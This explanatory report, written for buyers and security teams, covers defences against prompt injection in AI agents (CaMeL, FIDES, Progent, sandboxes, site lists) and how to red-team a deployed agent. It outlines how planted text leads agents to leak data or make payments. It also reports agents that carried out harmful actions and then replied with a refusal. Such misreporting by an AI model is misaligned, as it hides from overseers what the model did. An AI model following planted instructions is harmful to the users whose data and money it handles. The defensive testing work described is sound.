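According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, while using nearly three times as many tokens. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a larger loss on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents do together. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

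CaMeL can complete fewer tasks when its data policies are on. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with policies on, about half as many as with them off. With policies on, the paper's own system completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL. Attacks on that system succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. The number of tasks lost therefore depends partly on how the system is implemented.

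It depends even more on whether the agent can plan the task in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan because of something it reads, such as a checkout page that requires it to log in first. The four models in the paper's main comparison completed between 10% and 60% of these tasks without a defence, and none with CaMeL.

Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning, which favours CaMeL, while all 60 of *AgentDyn*'s tasks require it, which puts CaMeL at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which ruled out one way of handling an unexpected step. A company that processes invoices by a fixed procedure should expect a loss closer to the AgentDojo figure than a company whose agent shops on unfamiliar websites should.

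### FIDES: hiding only what is untrusted

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner change its plan. FIDES hides a piece of data only if showing it would lower the planner's label, so the planner can still read trusted results. If the planner's next step depends on hidden text, it can query a quarantined model that must choose from a fixed set of answers. For example, it can check whether an email requests a meeting and receive only "yes" or "no". Whoever wrote the email can influence that answer, but a single yes or no can't carry a new instruction.

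The rules can also set different requirements for different parts of a call. Costa and colleagues give the example of a message whose recipient must come from trusted data but whose text may come from a web search. For a payment, a company could require a trusted account number but accept a reference copied from the invoice.

The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks the agent completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking it.

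| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss in three areas. It did worse on travel tasks because the rules already allowed most of the calls they needed, and GPT-4o had trouble working with hidden values. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's completion rate on those tasks rose to 68%.

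In the attack tests without label checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. None succeeded against FIDES with the checks on. The guarantee therefore comes from the checks, while hiding data mainly lets the agent complete more tasks under them.

However, the researchers used the benchmark's own attacks to assign labels, marking a field as untrusted if any attack used it. The result shows that FIDES enforces correct labels, but a company has to assign labels without a list of future attacks. FIDES also assumes that user messages are trustworthy. It blocks direct transfers of secret data, but an observer might still infer some of that data from the agent's behaviour.

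### Progent: rules for each call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) requires less rebuilding because it sits between an existing agent and its tools. It uses a list of rules to allow or forbid each tool call according to the tool's name and arguments. Forbidding rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A rule for the invoice might let the agent create drafts only for the supplier's account on file.

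The right rules vary with the task, so a language model writes them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software then compares the old policy, *P*, with the proposed one, *P′*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, Progent applies the change automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent requires approval for any rule change unless the new rules allow nothing the old ones didn't. This guarantees that the agent's permissions can't grow without approval, even if an attacker has misled the model that writes the rules. It doesn't guarantee that the initial rules were right or that the approver will refuse a bad change.

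In their main test, Shi and colleagues reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, with little or no loss of completed tasks. They approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. Automatic approval makes the whole system's result more impressive, but it also removed the guarantee, so the 1.0% partly reflects the rule-writing model's judgement. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so careful review may be more realistic than with an agent that asks about every command.

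*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool result may lead Progent's update step to relax the rules. Requiring approval prevents this only if the approver notices.

Rules can also be too strict. On *AgentDyn*'s tasks, attacks on the Progent-protected agents succeeded less than 2% of the time, but the agents completed only 3% to 25% of the tasks when there was no attack. Those tasks have more tools than AgentDojo's, and the rule-writing model had trouble setting accurate permissions for the tools. Its mistakes accumulated until Progent was blocking almost every useful tool.

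### The June 2026 reproduction

Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools of this kind, repeated the Progent test in June 2026. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. Averaged over three runs, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, or to 2.6% under an adaptive attack on the model that writes the rules.

Progent cut the attack success rate from about 39% to 6%, and to 4% under the adaptive attack. These figures exclude the calendar and email tasks, where every attack failed even without Progent.

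Under attack, the agent also completed fewer of its tasks with Progent (27%) than without it (45%), and the defended runs made about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues had found little or no drop in task completion with GPT-4o. The small model may have written worse rules, but the two tests differ in too many ways to confirm this.

The reproduction didn't test the hardest attacks: those optimised using access to the model's internals, and those that reach the attacker's goal solely through calls the rules already allow. The second kind is especially important because Progent has no rule to stop it. The reproduction also doesn't show how a stronger agent would behave, or whether CaMeL and FIDES would resist adaptive attackers.

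### Sandboxes and site lists

Operating-system sandboxes are cruder than these designs but already widely available. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the Codex sandbox, which by default lets commands write only to the workspace and temporary directories and gives them no network access. The operating system enforces these limits on every sandboxed command, whether the user, the agent or an attacker suggested it.

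The sandbox also protects some of its own controls. Codex's settings directory stays read-only even inside a workspace where the agent can write. This addresses the requirement that attackers be unable to tamper with the monitor.

Codex's cloud version adds another limit by dividing a job into two phases. During setup, the machine can download software and use secrets such as access keys. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, so a hijacked agent can't leak them. By default, it also disconnects the agent from the internet.

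If a job needs the internet, an administrator can list the permitted destinations. A rule that denies a destination always overrides one that allows it. OpenAI warns that its protection against attackers who manipulate internet addresses is incomplete and recommends additional network controls for companies that face this threat.

A sandbox guarantees nothing about actions inside its limits. An agent can still ruin the project it is working on and send data to any destination an administrator permits. The limits themselves hold only if the operating system and the settings are correct. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks fail because of the default limits, so buyers have no equivalent of the CaMeL and FIDES figures.

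Chrome applies a similar idea to websites. Parker describes two lists of origins (roughly, websites) for each task. The agent may read sites on one list, and may read, click and type on sites on the other. Under the full design, the browser doesn't send the model content from unlisted sites, such as an unrelated advertisement embedded in a shop's page. A hijacked agent could therefore pass information only to sites where it is already allowed to act.

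The lists depend on judgement, because a model decides whether a new site is relevant to the task, without seeing the site's content. Software then enforces the decision. A separate fixed check restricts web addresses written by the agent to known public ones, because an address can contain private data.

Origin sets don't protect against hostile text on a listed site. A shopper's agent, for example, needs to read the shop's pages, including any customer reviews. The first version was weaker than the full design because it tracked only the sites where the agent could act. Google doesn't say how many tasks are lost, but Parker says the company will adjust the system to reduce unnecessary friction.

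### Where the guarantees end

All of these designs can enforce the wrong decision perfectly if they start from a wrong label. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The attacker controlled an entry in a database of job applicants. One agent retrieved the entry as untrusted data, but a coordinating agent summarised it in its instructions to a third agent. The third agent treated those instructions as trusted and sent the applicants' details to an outside address, even though each agent had followed its own rules.

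To address this, the researchers sent instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In a larger test on five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the separate channels. The extra protection reduced the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by an average of 3.2 percentage points. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test can't show how much CaMeL would help against attacks strong enough to hijack that model.

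Even when labels and rules are correct, an attacker can still misuse the permissions a task requires. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within those permissions, such as a seller manipulating an agent into preferring one legitimate product over another. Similarly, a rule that limits payments to known suppliers still allows a payment to the wrong one or for the wrong amount. A company can add a rule that checks the amount against a purchase order, but only if it foresees the problem and has a reliable order.

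Information can also escape without the agent sending a forbidden message. If an agent makes a particular call only when a secret file contains a certain word, anyone who can observe the call learns something about the file. Costa and colleagues say that a rule strict enough to prevent this would essentially forbid the agent from taking publicly visible actions after reading anything secret. CaMeL's developers demonstrated similar leaks in their own system.

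### Why products still use flexible evaluators

Strict limits require someone to decide in advance what each task may need. Shi and colleagues use a language model because they consider it impractical to write separate rules by hand for every possible request. FIDES needs a label for every data source, and CaMeL needs advance descriptions of what each tool returns. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a less predictable check because a reasoning evaluator can judge actions that nobody foresaw.

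Developers also worry that people will turn off a protection that keeps interrupting them. Some Claude Code and Codex users switched off prompts or gave the agent full access, but the companies' figures don't show how many were reacting to strict limits rather than to frequent prompts. Sometimes the limit doesn't work in the user's environment. If a container prevents the Codex sandbox from running, OpenAI advises turning the sandbox off and relying on the container for isolation.

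Codex combines the two approaches by having its reviewer judge requests to leave the sandbox. This interrupts the user much less often, but the sandbox no longer guarantees protection against actions the reviewer exempts. The reviewer's policy requires it to deny any action of critical risk, but the reviewer still has to recognise the risk. Progent could also use an evaluator to approve or refuse new permissions, but the evaluator's mistakes would then lead to wrong permissions.

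To guard against the worst outcomes, a company can add limits that the evaluator cannot lift. Progent supports permanent rules that take precedence over those written for a particular task. In the invoice example, a permanent rule could restrict payments to accounts in the vendor file and cap the amount, while the evaluator decides whether the payment matches the clerk's request. If the evaluator is wrong, the company might pay a real supplier money it doesn't owe, but the agent couldn't send the money to an account the attacker put in the email.

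## How can a buyer or security team test the whole system?

A company that restricts its invoice agent to accounts in the vendor file still has to check that the restriction works in its own installation, and find out what an attacker can do without breaking the restriction. It can't learn either from published results, because other testers used different tools, permissions and settings. The company needs to attack a copy of its own system, where a successful attack does no damage.

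The team first needs written permission from whoever owns each system the test will touch. If the agent or evaluator runs on a vendor's servers, that includes the vendor.

### Fixing what is under test

Two installations of the same product can behave differently, so the team starts by recording what it will test. *Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, lists what an assessment may need to cover, including model versions, prompts, tools, credentials, permissions, memory, other agents, transaction limits and the points where a person must approve. AIUC sells certification for agents, so it gains when companies commission more tests. But it is right that a test of the model alone can't show whether a company has configured the whole system safely.

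For Claude Code, the record would include the product version, the models running the agent and the classifier, the classifier's rules, and the list of trusted services. For Codex, it would include the approval setting, the sandbox limits, the permitted network destinations, and the reviewer's policy.

The team should test the settings people use. Almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a test on a fresh installation would miss whatever those rules let through. A team can collect its users' rules and test both the standard configuration and the most permissive one it finds.

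It should also list every mailbox, shared folder, code repository and chat channel the agent can read, and note who can write to each. Testers will put their hostile text where outsiders can write.

### Choosing the harms and the tasks

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) shows why testers need to measure each kind of harm separately. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that tests AI systems. Its staff tried to make an agent do five things the user hadn't asked for, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. They succeeded 57% of the time on average, but large-scale data theft seldom worked, while running a malicious program, which can enable many other attacks, often did. The agent ran on a 2024 model, so the percentages are out of date, but an average would be just as uninformative for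 a newer model.

The team should define each harm as an event that software can detect, such as a payment to an account outside the vendor file. To decide which harms matter most, AIUC suggests looking at the largest sum the agent can move and how fast, how many sensitive records it can read, and how long the company would need to notice and reverse a mistake.

The agent's legitimate task also affects the results. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) planted instructions in emails and gave an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro one of two jobs. The agent tried to follow the planted instructions 97% of the time when the user had asked it to reply to the emails, compared with 17% when the user had asked for a summary. Replying already involves sending messages, so the attacker's request fitted the job. A test of the invoice agent should therefore include tasks in which it prepares payments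 as well as tasks in which it only reads.

### Building a copy that can't do harm

The copy needs the same tools and rules as the live system, but no real money, customers or secrets. For example, Inspect Evals' *CodeIPI* (2026), a test suite for programming agents, plants dummy secrets in the agent's environment and blocks the network. Any attempt to send a secret out fails, but the scoring software can still detect it because the secret appears in the session's records. The software also computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of every file before each run, so it can detect later changes that would give an attacker lasting access.

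Blocking network access makes the test safe but less realistic. Zhao and colleagues used live test accounts partly because a simulated mailbox may record an unsafe email without showing whether it would have been delivered. A reasonable compromise is to let the copy connect only to servers the team controls, so the team can see what arrives. Testers should confirm that the copy can't reach anything else before they plant any hostile text.

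Every run should also start from the same saved state. Otherwise, a file or memory that one attack changed could affect the next result.

### Running the tasks and recording what happened

The team runs each legitimate task without an attack, then again with hostile text placed somewhere an outsider could write. The clean runs show whether the agent can do the job and how often the evaluator interferes. They should include harmless actions that resemble dangerous ones, such as a genuine first payment to a new supplier, because otherwise an evaluator that blocks everything unusual would score perfectly.

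For every action, the team records the proposed call, whether it went to the evaluator, what the evaluator received, the verdict, the time taken, and what changed as a result. AIUC recommends relying on records like these instead of the agent's account of its reasoning, which may not match how it decided.

The agent's final message can also mislead testers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* that agents built with two common toolkits, from OpenAI and Google, often carried out a harmful action and then replied with a refusal. A tester who read only the refusal would wrongly count the attack as a failure.

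### Comparing configurations to locate a weakness

If an attack on the full system succeeds, the result alone doesn't show which protection failed. The team can find out by running the same scenarios with protections added one at a time. These invented results are for 300 scenarios:

| Configuration | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 60 |
| Agent with evaluator | 24 |
| Agent with evaluator and sandbox | 6 |

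The agent by itself resisted 240 attacks. Adding the evaluator prevented 36 more, which left 24 that succeeded. Adding the sandbox prevented 18 of those. The team then checks the logs to see how many of the 24 the evaluator approved and how many never reached it.

Testers should compare the results scenario by scenario, because agents vary from run to run and some results will change by chance. If the evaluator made no difference and six results changed, all six would change in the same direction only about one time in 32.

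Some products need a different test sequence. Codex's reviewer judges requests to leave the sandbox, so without a sandbox it has nothing to judge. A team testing Codex can compare the agent with full access, the agent in a sandbox that it can't ask to leave, and the agent in a sandbox with the reviewer on. Attacks that succeed only in the last configuration probably needed the reviewer's approval. Anthropic's published comparison of Codex settings didn't include the second configuration.

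A strong agent may resist every attack, which leaves the evaluator untested. In that case, the team can test the evaluator without hijacking the agent by replacing one of the agent's proposed calls with the action an attacker would want and checking whether the evaluator blocks it. As in Anthropic's study of paid testers, though, a substituted action may be easier to catch than one a hijacked agent would choose.

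### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attacks that achieved the attacker's goal, divided by attacks run |
| Attempt rate | Attacks the agent tried to carry out, divided by attacks run |
| Completed tasks | Legitimate tasks finished correctly, divided by tasks started, with separate figures for clean and attacked runs |
| False-block rate | Harmless actions the evaluator blocked, divided by harmless actions it reviewed |
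| Delay | Time from proposal to verdict: the median, the slowest 5% and the number of timeouts |
| Unreviewed share | Actions that changed something without a verdict, divided by all actions that changed something |

The attempt rate matters because an agent can try to carry out an attack and fail only because it lacks the skill. Cao and colleagues tested a small model, UI-TARS, that attempted 79% of the attacks on a copy of a shopping site but completed none because it couldn't manage the steps. A company that looked only at the completion rate might switch to a more capable model and find that the attacks succeed.

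Similarly, two models can look equally good on attack results alone but differ in how many tasks they complete. In Inspect Evals' results for older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each resisted 30 of 35 attacks, but GPT-4o completed 73% of its programming tasks, compared with 44% for GPT-4o mini.

To measure the false-block rate, a person has to check the blocked actions. The team should count outright blocks separately from actions that the evaluator refers to a person.

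To find what share of the agent's actions went unreviewed, the team has to compare the evaluator's log with the records of the machines, mailboxes and payment systems the agent used.

### How many scenarios are enough?

A team that wants to show that attacks rarely succeed can choose the number of scenarios in advance. If no attack succeeds, the number of independent scenarios needed to rule out a success rate of *p* or more, with 95% confidence, is

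*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

| Success rate to rule out | Scenarios needed with no success |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To support a 1% limit, the team would need 473 scenarios if one attack succeeded and 628 if two did. It should choose the number of scenarios before testing, because adding more until the result looks acceptable makes the stated confidence too high.

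The scenarios also have to be independent, so 299 rewordings of one attack on one task don't count as 299 scenarios. The scenarios should vary in the user's task, where the hostile text arrives and the harm the attacker wants.

A team that can do 1,500 runs could test 300 scenarios five times each or 60 scenarios 25 times each. If no attack succeeds, the cautious upper limit on the attack success rate, which treats repeated runs as adding no information, is about 1% for the first plan and 5% for the second. Testing more scenarios is therefore usually better than repeating the same ones more often.

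Repeating each attack some number of times is still worthwhile, because an attack that fails once may succeed on another try. When CAISI tried its five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The team should report both the share of runs in which the attack succeeded and the share of scenarios in which it succeeded at least once. The second figure better reflects the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

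Testers need a separate sample of harmless actions to measure how often the system blocks them by mistake. If the true rate is about 1%, measuring it to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 actions. Zhao and colleagues' defence interrupted 9 of 899 harmless calls, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.9%.

A company that can't run 299 scenarios can still learn a lot from 60. That is too few to establish a low upper limit on the attack success rate, but a single successful attack is enough to show that something needs fixing.

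### Scenarios and testers the system hasn't met

The team will probably adjust the evaluator's rules after the system fails some early test scenarios, and the adjusted system will do better on those scenarios whether or not it has improved generally. The team should therefore hold back other scenarios until the settings are final. If it later changes a rule because the system failed one of these, that scenario has been used for tuning and the team needs a new one.

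Testers can also use held-out scenarios to check whether their attacks work on new tasks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of the office tasks in AgentDojo, then tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and chat settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular company's system.

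The team also needs testers who adapt their attacks, because a fixed list would have missed this. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. They found at least one successful attack on every model, although some models resisted attacks much better than others.

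Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Testers who develop attacks on a weaker system may therefore see them fail on a stronger one and wrongly conclude that it is safe. They should develop attacks against the exact configuration under test, with access to the evaluator's rules and the logs that show where each attempt failed.

No company can repeat a contest of that size, so the choice of testers matters. A buyer can check whether the testers have broken comparable systems before. It can also run a published set of attacks for comparison. Good testers who adapt their attacks to the system should succeed at least as often as those attacks.

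The calculation behind the 299 scenarios doesn't apply to adaptive testing, because adaptive testers look for the worst case instead of drawing a random sample. The useful results are how much effort they needed to find a working attack and how reliably that attack succeeded.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Reading thousands of session records takes a long time, so researchers often have language models do it. Cao and colleagues tested this approach on 100 records they had also labelled by hand. Three models each judged whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it.

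| Grader | Correct on attempts | Correct on completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| Majority vote of the three | 98% | 95% |

They call the majority vote "highly reliable", and it may be good enough for their benchmark, where attacks often succeeded. It is less suitable for a system where attacks rarely succeed. Suppose 3 of 300 attacks succeed and a grader mislabels 5% of successes and 5% of failures. It would count about 15 failures as successes and report about 18 successes, six times the true number. A grader that mostly erred by missing successes might report none. The accuracy figures don't show which kind of mistake the graders made.

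Voting didn't help with the more important judgement, which was about completion. The majority was right 95% of the time, the same as GPT-4o alone. With only 100 records, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. A grader that reads the full record also reads the attacker's text, which could influence the grade.

Software that checks the outcome directly avoids most of these problems. It can look for a new payment, a changed file or a message that arrived at an outside address, and text in the session can't make it misreport what happened. Chen and colleagues' DTap uses such checks for each of its attacks.

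Software checks can be wrong too. In April 2026, Inspect Evals corrected CodeIPI's check for leaked secrets, which hadn't covered the results that tools returned. The published model scores date from five days before the correction, so they may not count some leaks. Testers should trigger each harm once and confirm that the check detects it.

Some questions still need judgement, such as whether a summary was misleading or whether the planted text caused a mistake. A team can use a model to answer these, but a person should read every apparent success and a random sample of the apparent failures.

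### Published test suites

A team can reuse some existing tests. Inspect Evals, an open collection of AI tests, includes CodeIPI and AgentDojo, and CAISI has published an extension of AgentDojo with corrected scenarios and additional harms.

| Suite | What it offers | Main limitation for a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks | Long public, so developers may have tuned against it |
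| CodeIPI | 35 attacked and 10 clean programming tasks | No successes in 35 would rule out only rates above about 8% |
| VPI-Bench | 306 attacks through copies of shopping, travel, news, chat and email sites | Relies on model graders |
| LivePI | 169 attacks on a real machine with test accounts | Built around one agent, OpenClaw |
| DTap | 6,682 tasks, including harmless ones, in more than 50 simulated environments | The simulated services may differ from the buyer's |

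These suites are most useful as a first check and as models for a company's own scenarios. A suite run as published may not test the product the company bought. CodeIPI's published results, for example, come from a simple agent with two tools, so they don't cover Claude Code's classifier or Codex's reviewer. The team has to move the scenarios into its own copy of the product and connect them to its own tools.

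### When to test again

A test result describes the system as it was on the day of the test. AIUC lists changes that should lead a company to reconsider the result, including a new model, prompt, tool, data source, permission or spending limit, as well as an incident or a newly discovered kind of attack. If the company can show that a change did not affect the rest of the system, it can repeat only the affected tests. For example, a new payment tool would require new payment scenarios, while a new evaluator model could affect every verdict.

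Vendors can also change a hosted product without the customer doing anything, as Anthropic has done with Claude Code's classifier. To help notice such changes, a company could run a small set of scenarios automatically every week, then run the full test if a result is unexpected.

Existing standards set different testing schedules. HITRUST, which certifies security practices, requires tests before a company deploys a new model or significantly changed infrastructure, and at least once a year. AIUC's standard calls for outside tests of tool calls at least every three months. Even three months is a long time for products that change this quickly, so scheduled tests can't replace tests after important changes.

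### What official guidance asks for

CAISI advises continually improving shared tests, adapting attacks to the system, reporting each harm separately and allowing repeated attempts. It doesn't set a success rate that counts as safe. According to MeriTalk, CAISI has also asked companies how they measure and improve the security of their agents, to help it develop guidelines and evaluation methods.

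David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises companies to focus on ordinary software that limits what the agent can do, because some risk of prompt injection will remain. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use of a language model. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

He recommends logging enough to notice failed tool calls, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Attackers usually need several tries to get an attack right, so these failures can be an early sign of one. During the assessment, the team can check whether its own failed attacks raised an alert and whether anyone responded.

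OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk, which is a good reason to test for it, but the ranking doesn't specify how many scenarios a company should run or what result it should accept. The Australian government standard *Test for safety, robustness, and reliability* requires agencies to test response times and safety measures, including with harmful inputs, but lists attempts to break the system's security only as something they "should" do. Such attempts ought to be compulsory for an agent that reads outsiders' text and can spend money.

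### What a certificate covers

Buyers can also look for a certificate, and two of the main ones are ISO 42001 and AIUC-1. ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. Its certificates last three years, with yearly checks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard, covers particular agents and combines a yearly audit with quarterly technical tests.

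According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), the vendor and assessors choose which agent to examine, AIUC helps the vendor find and fix gaps, AIUC runs the attacks, and an auditor reviews the evidence. Schellman, which sells these audits, says most organisations finish in about four to eight weeks.

The programming tool Cursor has been tested this way. Moras, in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, writes that testers ran several thousand scenarios against its desktop and cloud agents in a representative business configuration. The safeguards included Cursor's own command reviewer, which is called Auto-review, like OpenAI's. This is better evidence about the whole system than a test of the model alone would be. But Moras reports only that Cursor passed, and doesn't give an attack success rate, a false-block rate or the passing threshold. A buyer should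 read the detailed report, which Cursor makes available through its website, instead of relying on the announcement.

The buyer's configuration may also differ from the representative one. If the buyer's users have written broad allow rules or connected a payment system, the certification tests may not have covered the most dangerous actions. Human approval for sensitive tools is an optional control in AIUC-1, so a certified product may not have it.

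In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser also questions AIUC's incentives, because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. He compares this to credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. The insurance does give AIUC a reason to be careful, but an insurer can also protect itself by charging more or excluding some risks from coverage.

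AIUC itself says that a certificate doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace a company's own judgement. Zeltser sensibly advises treating the report as useful evidence, checking exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data it covers, and asking for the latest quarterly results.

### Questions for a vendor

A buyer has the most influence before it signs, so it should ask for evidence then and write any continuing obligations into the contract. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* recommends putting audit requirements in procurement contracts and tracking problems until the vendor fixes them. The buyer can gather some of the evidence by testing its own copy of the system, for example with the evaluator disconnected, but only the vendor can document changes to a hosted model.

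| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which actions run without reaching the evaluator? | A list of exemptions for the buyer's settings, and logs of every unreviewed action in a trial |
| What does the evaluator read? | The full input for several verdicts, including any that the vendor's servers handle |
| How often do attacks succeed, and how much does the evaluator help? | Results for each scenario with the evaluator on and off, with the number of runs and all product versions |
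| Who attacked the system, and what did they know? | The testers' record, their time and number of attempts, and a statement of which scenarios the vendor had seen |
| How often does the evaluator stop legitimate work? | False blocks in a sample of real actions, with its size and an explanation of who labelled them |
| What happens when the evaluator gives no verdict? | A demonstration with the evaluator disconnected, overloaded and returning an unreadable answer |
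| Which limits hold if the evaluator is wrong? | A demonstration in which the evaluator approves a forbidden payment and other software still blocks it |
| What can the vendor change without asking? | A history of changes to models and rules, a contractual notice period and the results of tests after each change |
| What does the certificate cover? | The full report, with the configuration, findings, exceptions and latest quarterly results |
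| Could the buyer investigate an incident? | An exported session that shows each action, what the evaluator read, its verdict and the effect |
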